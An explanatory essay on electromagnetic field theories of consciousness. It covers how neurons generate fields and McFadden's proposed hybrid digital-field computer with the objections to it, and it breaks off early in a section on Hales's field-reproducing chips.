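# Artificial neurons and chips designed to generate brain-like electromagnetic fields

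## How neurons make electric fields and why some theories place consciousness there

Active neurons produce electric and magnetic fields. Neuroscientists mostly use these fields to measure brain activity, since instruments can record them from outside the cells and even from outside the head. A few theorists hold that phenomenal consciousness (there being something it is like to be a system) resides in the field itself. They conclude that a computer that copied the brain's signalling without generating a comparable field would not be conscious, however well it behaved.

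Two of these theorists have proposed hardware based on their theories. Johnjoe McFadden, of the University of Surrey, wants a computer in which digital logic and an electromagnetic field influence each other. Colin Hales, of the University of Melbourne, wants chips that reproduce the fields of neurons. Both proposals are speculative, and both depend on the brain's field doing something that its wiring cannot.

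### From membrane currents to recorded fields

A neuron's membrane is a thin insulating layer containing protein pumps that keep ion concentrations different on its two sides. *Magnetoencephalography* (Hämäläinen et al., 1993) gives sodium concentrations of about 20 millimoles per litre inside the cell and 140 outside, and potassium concentrations of about 140 inside and 5 outside. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. When channels in the membrane open, these differences drive ions through them.

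Channels open in two main circumstances. At a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, transmitter molecules open channels in the receiving cell, and the resulting current lasts tens of milliseconds. If these currents raise the cell's voltage to a threshold of about −40 millivolts, more channels open and the cell fires an action potential, or spike. This pulse lasts about a millisecond and travels down the axon, the cell's output fibre.

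In both cases the current flows in a loop, entering the cell at one place, leaving through the membrane at another, and returning through the salty fluid outside. Physiologists call the place where current enters the cell a sink and the place where it leaves a source. The fluid has some electrical resistance, so the returning current sets up small voltage differences along its path, which are the electric field outside the cell. An endogenous field is an electric or magnetic field that a brain or device generates by its own activity. According to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*, the inrush of sodium during a spike makes a sink and a sharp negative deflection outside the cell, and the slower outflow of potassium then makes a source and a smaller positive deflection. The deflections measure tens to hundreds of microvolts, compared with tens of millivolts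 inside the cell.

The basic formula gives the potential around a single point of current in a uniform conductor:

φ = I / (4πσr)

Here φ is the potential, I the current, σ the conductivity of the tissue and r the distance from the point. The formula assumes that tissue conducts equally well everywhere and in every direction, and that current is proportional to the field, as *Reconciliation of weak pairwise spike-train correlations and highly coherent local field potentials* (2018) explains. Real tissue meets these conditions only roughly. For a current of 1 nanoampere and a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, a usual value for brain tissue, the potential is about 5 microvolts at 50 micrometres and about 0.27 microvolts at 1 millimetre.

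However, a neuron's current source always comes with a sink. If an equal and opposite current sits 100 micrometres behind the source, the potential at 1 millimetre drops to about 0.024 microvolts, a tenth of what the source alone would produce. The source and sink form a dipole, whose potential falls with the square of the distance, so a single neuron's field is very local.

Three kinds of recording pick up the combined field of many neurons. An electrode inside the tissue records the local field potential (LFP), which *From Maxwell's equations to the theory of current‐source density analysis* defines as the part of the signal below about 200 hertz; the spikes of individual cells appear above about 500 hertz. Electroencephalography (EEG) records potentials on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic field outside the head. Volume conduction theory applies to all the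 electrical signals, and *Computing extracellular electric potentials from neuronal simulations* (Ness, Halnes and colleagues, 2020) uses it to calculate spikes, LFPs and EEG.

Hämäläinen et al. give two reasons why EEG and MEG mostly reflect synaptic currents rather than spikes. A travelling spike acts like two dipoles pointing in opposite directions, so its field weakens faster with distance than that of a synaptic current. Synaptic currents also last longer, so those in neighbouring fibres overlap in time and add up, whereas spikes last about a millisecond and mostly don't overlap. A single synaptic current is still tiny, and Hämäläinen et al. estimate from the size of typical MEG signals that about a million synapses must be active together to produce an ordinary response to a sight or sound. Pyramidal cells, the large neurons of the cortex, stand parallel to one another, so their dipoles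 point the same way and their fields add up.

### How fields add, and why timing matters

Because the formula above is linear, fields from several sources add at each point without altering one another, a rule called superposition. Łęski, Lindén and colleagues (2013), in *Frequency Dependence of Signal Power and Spatial Reach*, apply it first to the parts of one neuron and then to all the neurons of a population.

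Suppose 10,000 neurons lie at the same distance from an electrode, point the same way, and each contribute a fluctuating signal of typical size 1. If they all fluctuate in step, the amplitudes add and the total has size 10,000. If they fluctuate independently, the variances add instead, so the total variance is 10,000 and the typical size of the signal is its square root, 100. In this example, synchronous firing makes the field a hundred times stronger than independent firing does.

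The fields of unsynchronised neurons therefore cancel only on average. At any given moment, their sum is usually above or below zero, by about 100 units in this example. Real cancellation happens where the cortex folds, because currents in neighbouring patches run in opposite directions and their fields oppose each other even when the currents are perfectly synchronised.

Random activity is very hard to detect from far away because its combined signal grows only with the square root of the number of neurons. With random timing, 16 billion neurons add up to only as much as about 126,000 in perfect step. Brake, Duc and colleagues (2024), in *A neurophysiological basis for aperiodic EEG and the background spectral trend*, simulated single neurons in detail and scaled the result up to 16 billion with independent timing. No realistic settings gave a detectable EEG, and the predicted spectrum was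 about four orders of magnitude below real recordings.

Neurons do not need to be perfectly synchronized to produce a strong field. If every pair among the 10,000 neurons has a correlation of just 0.1, the total is about 3,200 units, roughly 32 times the random total and a third of the synchronous one. Brake and colleagues similarly found that, across the whole cortex, peak correlations of 0.06 to 0.12 between neighbouring neurons would be enough to produce a normal EEG. The brain's large-scale field therefore mainly reflects the activity neurons share, even when they are only weakly correlated.

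Synchrony also affects whether the field can influence neurons. A neuron's membrane contains channels that respond to voltage, so an electric field outside the neuron can slightly change how likely it is to fire. When one neuron influences another through the field, without a synapse, this is called ephaptic coupling. Experiments on brain tissue have detected it, but the effects are small. According to *LFPy*, a description of a simulation tool, potential differences in the fluid outside neurons are typically well under a millivolt, about a hundredth of the voltage across the membrane. A resting neuron needs a shift of about 30 millivolts to reach the threshold for firing. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, replies that many neurons are already close to threshold, and that a change of less than a millivolt can determine whether they fire.

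### A field without waves

Writers on consciousness often describe the brain's electromagnetic fields as waves that interfere. In physics, two waves that reach the same place after travelling different distances reinforce or oppose each other depending on the difference. This matters only if the distances are a fair fraction of a wavelength.

The brain's electric fields have wavelengths far longer than the head is wide. A 40 hertz rhythm, in the gamma range that consciousness research often focuses on, has a wavelength of 7,500 kilometres in a vacuum. Tissue conducts electricity, which makes the wavelength much shorter. Wang, Peterchev and colleagues (2024), in *Quasistatic approximation in neuromodulation*, give the wavelength in tissue as λ ≈ 2πδ. Here δ = √(2/(ωμσ)) is the depth at which the field has faded to about a third, ω is 2π times the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability and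 σ is the conductivity. With a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, δ is about 145 metres and the wavelength about 900 metres. That is about 4,500 times the width of a 20-centimetre head, so the field on one side lags the field on the other by less than a tenth of a degree of phase.

Physicists call such a field quasi-static because it changes so slowly for its size that it follows its sources almost at once and does not behave as a travelling wave. Each source has a fixed spatial pattern that grows and shrinks with the source's current, and the total field is the sum of these patterns. "Interference" in the brain means only this adding of slowly changing potentials. McFadden compares two thoughts in the brain to two stones thrown into a pond, whose ripples interfere. Ripples can form a pattern of crests and troughs because their wavelength is much shorter than the pond is wide. The brain's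 field has no such ripples, so its pattern comes from where the active neurons lie and when they fire.

Frank, Galinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Imaging of brain electric field networks with spatially resolved EEG*, argue that the approximation wrongly drops the displacement current, the term in Maxwell's equations that comes from a changing electric field. By restoring that term and treating tissue as unevenly conductive, they derive slow waves that run along tissue boundaries. If they are right, the brain's field changes over time in more complex ways than the standard account allows. But they agree that ordinary electromagnetic waves play effectively no part in the brain. Their wavelength of 3,000 kilometres at 10 hertz leaves out the conductivity of tissue. Including it gives a wavelength under 2 kilometres, still thousands of times the width of a head. Wang and colleagues also identify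 a weakness in the assumption that tissue acts as a pure resistor, since some measurements in living brains have found sizeable capacitive currents. Such currents would affect the accuracy of calculated fields more than the conclusion that the brain has no radio-like waves.

### The binding problem

The main argument for putting consciousness in this field starts from the binding problem, the question of how the brain joins separately processed features into a single experience. When someone watches a red ball roll past, different regions of the brain process its colour, shape and motion, yet the person sees one ball.

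McFadden's argument begins with the physicist Rolf Landauer's remark that information is physical. If so, joined information needs a physical carrier that is itself joined. An AND gate is a circuit element whose output switches on only when both inputs are on. That output is a single bit, so it cannot hold both inputs, and the inputs may have changed by the time it appears. The gate links the inputs through a chain of causes over time, but no part of it contains both at the same instant.

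McFadden argues that neurons are in the same position. Researchers have found cells that fire in response to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but such a cell's only output is its firing rate, which cannot encode the colour of her eyes and the shape of her nose. If the features are spread across many cells, the puzzle returns, because those cells are no more closely connected physically to one another than to the rest of the body. A field seems different because it is continuous and its value at each point depends on all the surrounding charges together. On this view, the field unites the features that separate neurons encode.

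The field does not clearly pass the test that the AND gate fails. By superposition, the potential at a point is a single sum, which does not preserve its terms (3 + 4 and 5 + 2 both make 7). Hermann von Helmholtz showed in 1853, as Hämäläinen et al. recount, that even complete knowledge of the field outside a conductor does not determine the currents inside it. McFadden likens the field to a television broadcast that a thousand phones can pick up in different places. But a phone recovers the picture by following a rapidly varying signal over time, which is the kind of joining he rejects in the gate. The whole spatial pattern of the brain's field holds far more information than any one point, but that pattern is spread across many points in much the same way as a pattern of activity is spread across many neurons.

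McFadden's own example of a field that computes has a related problem. He describes two transmitters whose fields overlap and a receiver that responds only when both are on. The fields only add together, and the receiver performs the AND operation. Because overlapping fields do not alter one another, any step that makes one piece of information depend on another has to happen in matter that responds to the field.

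The short range of these fields is also a problem. McFadden estimates that the electrical disturbance from one neuron's firing reaches only about 80 micrometres, a distance within which there are at most about 200 neurons. His theory relies on relays of synchronised neurons, connected in the ordinary way, to carry a conscious thought from one side of the brain to the other, so the wiring connects distant regions. The continuity of the field also does not separate one mind from another, since McFadden grants that the universe has a single electromagnetic field. The heart's magnetic field, measured at the chest, is a hundred to a thousand times stronger than the brain's outside the head, but nobody supposes that it is part of anyone's experience. A field theory therefore needs a rule for which part of the field is conscious. McFadden's rule is that a disturbance must be strong enough to alter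 the firing of neurons.

The argument still draws on the intuition that a unified experience should have a unified physical basis, and a continuous field is a more natural candidate for that basis than a collection of cells. This depends on whether experience has to resemble its physical basis in this way. Someone who thinks a process extended over time can underlie a unified experience does not need the field to explain that unity.

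McFadden also cites experiments, including one from David Leopold's laboratory in Tübingen in which monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared from a target area. Firing rates in two early visual areas did not track what the monkeys perceived, but changes in the local field potential did, mainly at 9 to 30 hertz. Field theories predict this, since they tie consciousness to synchrony and not to firing rates. But the local field potential largely reflects synaptic input, so a change in signals from elsewhere in the brain could alter it without altering the local firing rate, whether or not the field has anything to do with experience.

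### The theorists and their numbers

McFadden outlined his version, the conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) theory, in a 2000 book and developed it in two 2002 papers. Susan Pockett, a researcher at the University of Auckland, and the neurophysiologist E. Roy John independently arrived at similar theories around the same time. McFadden holds that the conscious field feeds back on neurons and so influences behaviour. In Pockett's theory, according to *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* (Sanfey, 2023), consciousness accompanies certain spatial patterns in the field but has no effect.

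In 2014, Adam Barrett gave a different argument for placing consciousness in the electromagnetic field, as *Integrated information theory* (2026) describes. He observed that fundamental physics describes continuous fields, not neurons or logic gates, and that the electromagnetic field is the one that readily forms complex configurations. In his view, neurons are scaffolding that lets a complex field arise. Kitchener and Hales go further in *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don’t Think, About Consciousness* (2022), treating everything in the brain above the scale of the atomic nucleus as electromagnetic. These arguments apply equally to rocks and laptops, so they still need an account of which fields are conscious. Kitchener and Hales acknowledge this gap but set it aside as a secondary issue.

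Field theories are a small part of research on consciousness. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* (Sattin, Magnani and colleagues, 2021) analysed 68 articles from 2007 to 2017, covering 29 theories. Quantum theories were the most common, with 12 articles. Global workspace theories, which explain consciousness by the broadcasting of information across the brain, had 9, and integrated information theory, which explains it by how far a system's causal power exceeds that of its parts, had 8. No field theory was among the most common, and 18 of the 29 theories had a single article each. Kitchener and Hales, who want neuroscience to take electromagnetism more seriously, call electromagnetism "an undiscovered country" for the mainstream neuroscientist. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) faults both McFadden's and Pockett's field theories for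 lacking a detailed mathematical structure, which makes it hard to calculate from either theory how much consciousness a given field should have.

### Why a simulated field would not count

If consciousness is a property of the brain's electromagnetic field, a computer simulation of that field would not be conscious. Programs such as LFPy calculate the currents through a model neuron's membrane, then use the point-source formula to calculate the potential at any chosen spot. In principle, the same method could cover an entire brain, but the result would be numbers in a computer's memory. The computer's own field would come from the switching of its transistors and would not have the shape or timing of the calculated field.

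Ordinary processors are especially poor candidates because engineers work to suppress stray electromagnetic cross-talk between their parts. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which assesses what various theories imply for AI, concludes that on a field theory a typical digital computer would be the wrong kind of physical system for consciousness. On such a theory, better software or a larger model would not change this.

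That conclusion is only as well supported as the theory behind it. Many philosophers and scientists think that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, in which case a simulation with the right organisation might be enough. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that studying humans cannot settle the matter, because in them the functional organisation and the biological material always occur together. Field theories are among the theories that assume the material matters.

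*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) observes that field theories rule out conventional computers but typically allow for conscious artificial systems, provided that local fields can connect and keep distinctive informational contents. Theorists differ on what else the hardware would have to do. On Pockett's theory the conscious field has no effects, so a device would only need to generate the right spatial pattern. On McFadden's, the field must also change what the device's components do next, which rules out a machine that merely gives off a brain-like field as a by-product of ordinary logic.

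## McFadden's design for a hybrid digital and field computer

According to McFadden's theory, a conscious machine needs an electromagnetic field that changes the behavior of the circuits that produce it. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden (2025) outlined such a machine, in which ordinary logic circuits would generate the field. He calls it a hybrid digital-electromagnetic-field computer, or HyDEMF. McFadden describes the architecture as "very sketchy", and his paper contains no prototype or simulation.

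The design copies a loop that, on the CEMI theory, already runs in the brain.

### The loop in the brain

Neurons write information into the brain's electromagnetic field by firing in step. McFadden (2023), in *Consciousness*, compares this to a filter, because synchronised neurons dominate the field and so determine most of the information it carries. A neuron's effect on the field also depends on its location. A neuron that responds to red and one that responds to the note middle C may fire at the same frequency, but they shape the field differently because they are in different parts of the brain.

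These contributions combine with one another and with the existing field. McFadden calls the result the output field and regards its formation as an analogue computation.

Neurons then respond to the output field through the voltage-sensitive channels in their membranes. The field is likely to affect only neurons already close to their firing threshold. McFadden cites laboratory work in which fields needed a gradient of 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre to influence firing, and he estimates that thousands or millions of aligned neurons must fire together to produce a field that strong. *The goo that binds us* (2026) gives a lower figure, 0.74 millivolts per millimetre, for fields that shift the timing of spikes.

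A neuron resembles a conducting tube in an insulating sleeve, so a voltage gradient along the tube changes the voltage across the membrane at each end. Roughly, a cell half a millimetre long in a gradient of 2 millivolts per millimetre has 1 millivolt between its ends, which changes the membrane voltage at either end by at most about half a millivolt. That is a small fraction of the shift a resting neuron needs to reach its threshold, but well above the membrane's random thermal fluctuations, which McFadden (2023), in *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, puts at about 13 microvolts.

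McFadden identifies these small pushes with conscious will and also uses them to explain learning. When someone practises the piano, the field nudges the right neurons towards firing, and connections between neurons that fire together grow stronger. Eventually the wiring can produce the movement without the field, and the skill becomes automatic.

The experiments behind the figures mostly applied outside fields to cells, slices of brain tissue or whole animals. They are good evidence that fields about as strong as the brain's own can change the timing of neurons' firing, but they don't show that those changes carry the content of a thought, as the theory requires. McFadden also points to brain-computer interfaces, which turn EEG signals into movements of a prosthetic limb. These devices prove that the field contains usable information, but they extract it with an electronic amplifier and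 a computer, and neurons may have no comparable ability.

### The three layers

HyDEMF's logic layer corresponds to the wired part of the brain. It would run digital logic and neural networks much as current computers do, but its activity must also generate a structured field, and some of its gates must respond to that field. McFadden suggests several kinds of chip for this layer, including field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose internal connections engineers can change after manufacture, and application-specific integrated circuits, which do one job only. He also suggests neural processing units, which specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks and would here also have to produce oscillating signals, and integrated circuits with built-in field sensors.

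Antennas inside the logic circuits would send signals as waves into the field layer, where they would overlap. Other parts of this layer would shape the waves. Dielectric resonators, made of insulating material, would trap waves of particular frequencies, and channels called waveguides would steer them. Metamaterials, which have a structure finer than the wavelength, could bend waves in ways that ordinary materials do not. McFadden describes this layer as a global workspace, in which a pattern could represent a whole image at once instead of pixel by pixel.

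The interaction layer feeds the local state of the field back to the logic by changing how logic gates behave. For this layer, McFadden lists transistors sensitive to electromagnetic fields, spintronic components (which use the magnetism of electrons as well as their charge), elements that combine optical and electronic signals, and detectors based on quantum dots, which are crystals a few nanometres across.

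The listed technologies work at very different frequencies, and McFadden does not choose among them. He also gives no field strength, number of components or circuit diagram.

Frequency matters because most of the field layer's parts handle microwaves or light. At 10 gigahertz a wave is 3 centimetres long in air and a little under 1 centimetre long in silicon, so it can form crests and troughs within a device. The brain's quasi-static field has no such waves, so HyDEMF would compute with a kind of interference that does not occur in the brain it is meant to imitate. The CEMI theory allows this, since it requires integrated information that has effects but does not specify a frequency. But findings about slow fields in brain tissue are then weak evidence about whether a microwave device would be conscious.

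### One signal's path round the loop

The components of McFadden's design suggest an example, although he does not give one himself. Suppose a camera sends the machine a picture of a red ball. In the logic layer, one unit switches on for red and another for round shapes. Each unit drives an antenna at 10 gigahertz while it is on, and a shared clock keeps the two antennas in step.

A detector in the interaction layer sits at the same distance from both antennas. Each antenna alone produces a field of strength 1 there. When the antennas oscillate in step, which is the machine's equivalent of synchronous firing, their fields add to a strength of 2. If they were half a cycle out of step, the fields would cancel and the detector would register nothing, even though both units were just as active.

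The detector turns the field into a small voltage on a transistor. If the transistor's threshold is set at a field strength of 1.5, it switches only when both antennas are on and in step. The logic layer can then pass this signal for "red and round" to other units. Those units drive their own antennas, which changes the field, and the loop repeats.

Ordinary logic gates would break this loop because designers give them wide safety margins to keep small disturbances from flipping them. HyDEMF would need gates that sit close to their switching points, as some neurons do, but noise could flip those gates as easily as the machine's own field could.

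### What changed between 2020 and 2025

McFadden had already predicted in 2020 that no computer that computes solely through matter would ever be conscious, whatever its complexity, architecture or speed. He estimated the brain's speed at a billion billion calculations per second and expected the prediction to be tested on faster computers within about a decade. The Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee passed that speed in 2022, but this did not settle the question because researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a computer is conscious.

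In his 2020 paper, McFadden briefly described an AND gate made of two transmitters and a receiver, and proposed that combinations of such gates could in principle carry out any algorithm. He suggested using artificial evolution to build a conscious machine, citing a circuit evolved at the University of Sussex that appeared to use electromagnetic coupling between its parts.

By 2025 McFadden doubted that evolution alone would match the brain's capacity in a reasonable time. Brains took around 500 million years to evolve, although electronics could evolve faster. He now proposes that engineers design the coupling into a conventional computer, perhaps using lessons from evolved circuits. The division into layers and the lists of hardware are new.

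His requirements for consciousness have changed less. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* gives his fullest definition, that a conscious system generates physically integrated information complex enough to encode thoughts, and that this information acts on the system to drive actions that report those thoughts. HyDEMF's three layers cover the integration and the action on the system but include no means of reporting, and McFadden leaves open whether the machine would need a body.

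### McFadden's reasons for building it

Engineers suppress electromagnetic cross-talk in computers, but no one did this for evolving brains. McFadden argues that neurons therefore inevitably began to affect their neighbours this way as brains became more densely packed. Natural selection would have favoured circuits that resist the interference where it did harm, with more insulation around the axons or neurons kept far from their thresholds, and more sensitive circuits where it helped. He thinks the resistant circuits became the nonconscious mind and the sensitive ones became the conscious mind.

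This is a reasonable account of how brains could have come to use fields, but the size of the benefit is unknown, and McFadden needs a further assumption to match field-sensitive circuits with conscious ones. He proposes the cerebellum as a structure that resists fields, because its tight folds make neighbouring currents oppose each other. Activity there seems to be nonconscious, which fits his theory, but rival theories explain this by the cerebellum's separate, parallel modules.

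A second argument concerns attention. People can whistle while riding a bicycle, but they cannot chat while doing long division. McFadden argues that this is because the nonconscious mind has many separate pathways, while all conscious thoughts share a single field and interfere with one another. A machine with a field layer would presumably have the same limit.

However, signals can share a field without disrupting one another. Hundreds of radio stations use the same electromagnetic field at once, and a receiver can pick out any one of them. In McFadden's comparison with stones thrown into a pond, the two sets of ripples also cross and continue unchanged. If conscious thoughts disrupt one another, the cause must lie in the neurons that respond to the field. McFadden's account of competing perceptions supports this, since he thinks the strongest signal wins through feedback among neurons.

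McFadden also points to energy efficiency. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku uses about 28 megawatts, 1.4 million times as much. He admits that nobody knows why the brain is so efficient, but he thinks fields may contribute. They can carry information without long wires, and they can bias many neurons towards or away from firing without triggering spikes, which use energy. Poom (2026), in *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, repeats the suggestion and compares the field to the small input that controls a larger current in a transistor.

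The comparison with Fugaku does not isolate the field's contribution to the brain's energy efficiency. Fugaku is a general-purpose supercomputer, and a fair test would compare the energy that a brain and a machine use on the same task. Brains also differ from processors in many other ways, such as sending slow signals and storing information where they process it. The brain's field is a by-product of currents that neurons need anyway, whereas HyDEMF would have to power its antennas and detectors. Any energy saving would depend on how much wiring they replaced.

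### The difficulties he admits

McFadden acknowledges that outside signals could disrupt the field. Unlike a transistor, which has well-defined states, a field varies continuously and responds to anything electrical nearby. He proposes shielding and error correction, perhaps modelled on the brain's ability to work in a noisy environment. Shielding is routine in electronics, but error correction is harder to fit into the design because digital machines usually correct errors by forcing each signal back to one of a few allowed values. Doing that to the field would erase the small continuous differences it is meant to provide.

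The design would also need field-sensitive gates to be developed, along with a version of the FPGA that a field could modulate. McFadden thinks a full machine might require new materials science, physics and computational theory.

McFadden is least certain about how the machine would learn. Today's neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. He knows of no established method for doing this with a field. He speculates that the brain's field might strengthen groups of neurons that produce coherent patterns, but concedes that this would lack the precision of backpropagation. He asks whether something similar might emerge by itself in HyDEMF but does not answer.

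### What the field can and cannot compute

The most serious technical objection to the design comes from superposition. In a linear medium, fields add without changing one another. Suppose the machine has N antennas, and antenna 1 oscillates with strength s₁, antenna 2 with strength s₂, and so on. The field at any one detector is then

r = g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + g_N s_N

Each g depends only on the layout and materials between one antenna and the detector. With many detectors, the field layer performs a matrix multiplication in the time the waves take to cross the device. This is useful because matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in current neural networks. Engineers have already built working processors that use microwaves and light this way.

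A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so adding more linear stages does not let the machine compute anything new. Making a decision requires a step whose output is not proportional to its input. In the red-ball example, that step is the transistor that switches at 1.5. If it switched at 0.5, it would respond to either antenna alone, and the device would compute OR instead of AND. The field would be the same in both cases, so the detector's threshold determines which operation the device computes.

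Interference does help compute the "exclusive or" function, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the two antennas are half a cycle out of step, the field at the detector is 1 when only the first antenna is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when both or neither are on. A detector that measures power responds to the square of the field, so its output is 1 when exactly one antenna is on and 0 otherwise. Interference cancels the two signals when both are present, but the squaring happens in the detector. A purely linear output could not compute this function, because its response to both inputs together must equal the sum of its responses to each.

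Wires can do the same job as a field layer, because currents from several wires add where the wires meet, and a transistor at the junction can supply the threshold. A field layer might save space or time, but it gives the machine no logical ability that an ordinary circuit lacks.

McFadden could reply that the field and the neurons have to be considered together. In 2020 he described how this might work in the brain. When only a few neurons fire in sync, their field is too weak to matter. As more join, the field becomes strong enough to recruit others, which strengthens it further, and activity suddenly spreads. This loop as a whole is nonlinear, but its threshold comes from the channels in the neurons' membranes, and the field delivers the sum of the neurons' signals.

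That reply may be enough for a theory of what is conscious. McFadden holds that consciousness is what the information in the field feels like from the inside, and that information could feel like something even if the field only performed addition. But the reply does not support his further claim that field computing gives minds or machines powers that digital logic lacks.

He also describes new signals as interfering with information already stored in the field. In the brain, the field follows its sources almost at once, so any stored information must be in the neurons' continuing activity. HyDEMF's resonators could hold a signal briefly. A good 10-gigahertz resonator, with a quality factor of 10,000, would lose most of its energy in about 0.16 microseconds, or 160 clock cycles of a 1-gigahertz processor. Storing information for longer would require memory in the logic layer.

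McFadden sometimes calls this kind of processing "quantum-like" because quantum computers also rely on interference, but he says it involves only classical fields. That limits what such a machine could do, because fifty quantum bits can be in a combination of about a million billion states, and a classical field would need a separate wave pattern for each one.

### Where one machine's field ends

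McFadden uses the unity of the field to explain the unity of experience, which raises the question of why experience stops anywhere. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, follow the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg in calling this the boundary problem. It has received little attention. In March 2023, they searched a database of academic papers and found 92 on the binding problem and consciousness but only 5 on the boundary problem, 3 of which were relevant.

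They divide the problem into five questions that a theory should answer: why experience seems to have a sharp edge, why that edge stays fairly stable over time, why smaller regions inside a brain do not seem to have experiences of their own, why larger groups such as choirs do not, and why two people's experiences remain separate. Electromagnetic fields make these questions difficult because they weaken with distance but never quite stop, so they have no natural edges.

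HyDEMF would have the same problem. Its field would extend into the room and overlap with the fields of phones, power cables and perhaps another HyDEMF nearby. If they all form a single field, the theory's proponents have to specify which part belongs to the machine.

McFadden argues that a disturbance in the field counts only if it is strong enough to change what neurons do. It must at least exceed thermal noise, which in practice takes many synchronised sources, so he thinks small networks are not conscious. He also requires the field to be complex enough to encode thoughts. A toaster's field is not, and neither is the brain's during some epileptic seizures, when neurons are highly synchronised but the field is too regular to carry much information. He adds that the head screens out most static electric fields and that high-frequency signals from phones are unlikely to affect slow brain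 rhythms.

This gives the theory a measurable criterion, but one that depends on the receiver as much as on the field. If HyDEMF's detectors responded to any field at least a hundredth as strong as the field 1 centimetre from an antenna, they would respond to antennas up to 1 metre away, because at 10 gigahertz field strength falls roughly in inverse proportion to distance beyond about a centimetre. Detectors ten times more sensitive would respond at up to 10 metres. A second machine 5 metres away would therefore be outside the conscious system with the less sensitive detectors and inside it with the more sensitive ones, even though the antennas and their fields were the same.

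A metal case would solve the practical problem, and McFadden already wants shielding to keep out noise. But the number of conscious subjects would then depend on whether the case is closed. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy make a similar objection to his claim that the conductive fluid around the brain is a shield. If someone could safely remove the fluid, or connect the fields of two neighbouring brains, the theory seems to predict that two people would merge into one. They also note that McFadden does not specify how much complexity is enough.

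McFadden has used his theory to explain opposite conclusions about split-brain patients, so it does not predict how many conscious subjects a brain should contain. Surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between these patients' hemispheres, usually to treat epilepsy. In 2020, McFadden accepted the common view that such patients have two separate consciousnesses. He explained that fields fade too quickly to cross the gap without relays of synchronised neurons, so information stays within each hemisphere. In *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, he cited newer studies suggesting that these patients remain a single conscious agent, and argued that his theory predicts this because the brain still has a single field.

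In *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics* (2014), Adam Barrett raised a related objection that earlier field theories, including McFadden's, imply that a slab of cortex could still report its experience after a surgeon had cut all its outgoing connections. McFadden's point about relays answers this, since the slab's field would be too weak to reach the speech areas by itself. But his point also implies that ordinary wiring determines which groups of neurons belong to one mind. The equivalent in HyDEMF would be the clock signal that synchronizes the antennas, which is a conventional digital component.

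Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose instead that field lines can form closed pockets, each of which is a separate subject. Whether two regions are joined or separate does not depend on the observer's motion, so a pocket would be an objective unit. They accept that there may be billions of simple subjects in and around a brain, and think human experience corresponds to the pocket that includes activity from short-term memory. Physicists have produced knotted and looped fields in the laboratory, but suitable pockets in the brain are still conjectural. Superposition is also a difficulty here, because outside fields pass straight through a pocket in a linear medium. A pocket could therefore have a boundary that does not isolate the region inside.

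Poom, who favours field theories, agrees that the field has no natural divisions. He lists closed regions and thresholds as possible solutions, but acknowledges that most field theories do not yet specify which fields are conscious. Designers of HyDEMF would therefore lack a clear target for the field layer.

### Digital machines and general intelligence

McFadden also gives a practical reason to build HyDEMF. He argues that "general intelligence is the gift of consciousness", so digital computers, which he thinks cannot be conscious, will never have general intelligence. His examples of what they lack are understanding a line by the war poet Wilfred Owen that compares red lips to bloodstained stones, working out how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle wheel (a problem he takes from the AI researcher Gary Marcus), and seeing at once that the object shown in a drawing of a Penrose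 triangle could not exist.

McFadden does not report testing a current model on any of these problems. For the poem, he imagines how a computer without access to literary criticism would respond. That condition excludes language models, because their training text includes criticism, but it would also exclude many people who studied Owen at school.

Digital systems have since done much that is hard to reconcile with his claim. According to GeekRadar (December 2026), in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported that its best result on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, matched or beat a human professional's work on 41.3% of projects.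 When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent managed 2.5%.

The remaining weaknesses are in the areas McFadden's examples would suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Physical tasks are harder still. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), the best general-purpose model controlling a simulated humanoid succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

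Digital models are improving quickly without any change in how they relate to electromagnetic fields, and these failures now reflect unreliability more than complete inability. A defender of McFadden could still see them as signs that something is missing. If these systems count as generally intelligent, either general intelligence does not require consciousness or some digital computers are conscious. The second possibility would refute the CEMI theory.

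In *Consciousness*, two years before the HyDEMF paper, McFadden separated intelligence from consciousness and described intelligence as "substrate independent", meaning that neurons, electronic circuits or insect colonies could all produce it. If he returned to that position, progress in digital AI would not refute his theory of consciousness. The case for HyDEMF would then have to rest on saving energy or on being conscious, since digital machines could supply the intelligence.

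## Hales's plan for chips that reproduce the fields of neurons

Colin Hales wants to copy the quasi-static field that neurons produce, starting from the currents that cross a membrane a few nanometres thick. McFadden leaves the choice of field to the engineers, and his machine could use microwaves or light. In Hales's chip, as in a neuron, the same structures would produce the field and respond to it, with no software and no separate layers for logic and field.

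### The claim that every correlate is electromagnetic

Scientists who study consciousness mostly look for its correlates, the kinds of brain activity that reliably accompany experience. Different theories propose different correlates, such as synchronous firing or the broadcasting of information across the brain. In *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, Hales and Ericson (2022) argue that every such correlate is electromagnetic, even when it is described in other terms.

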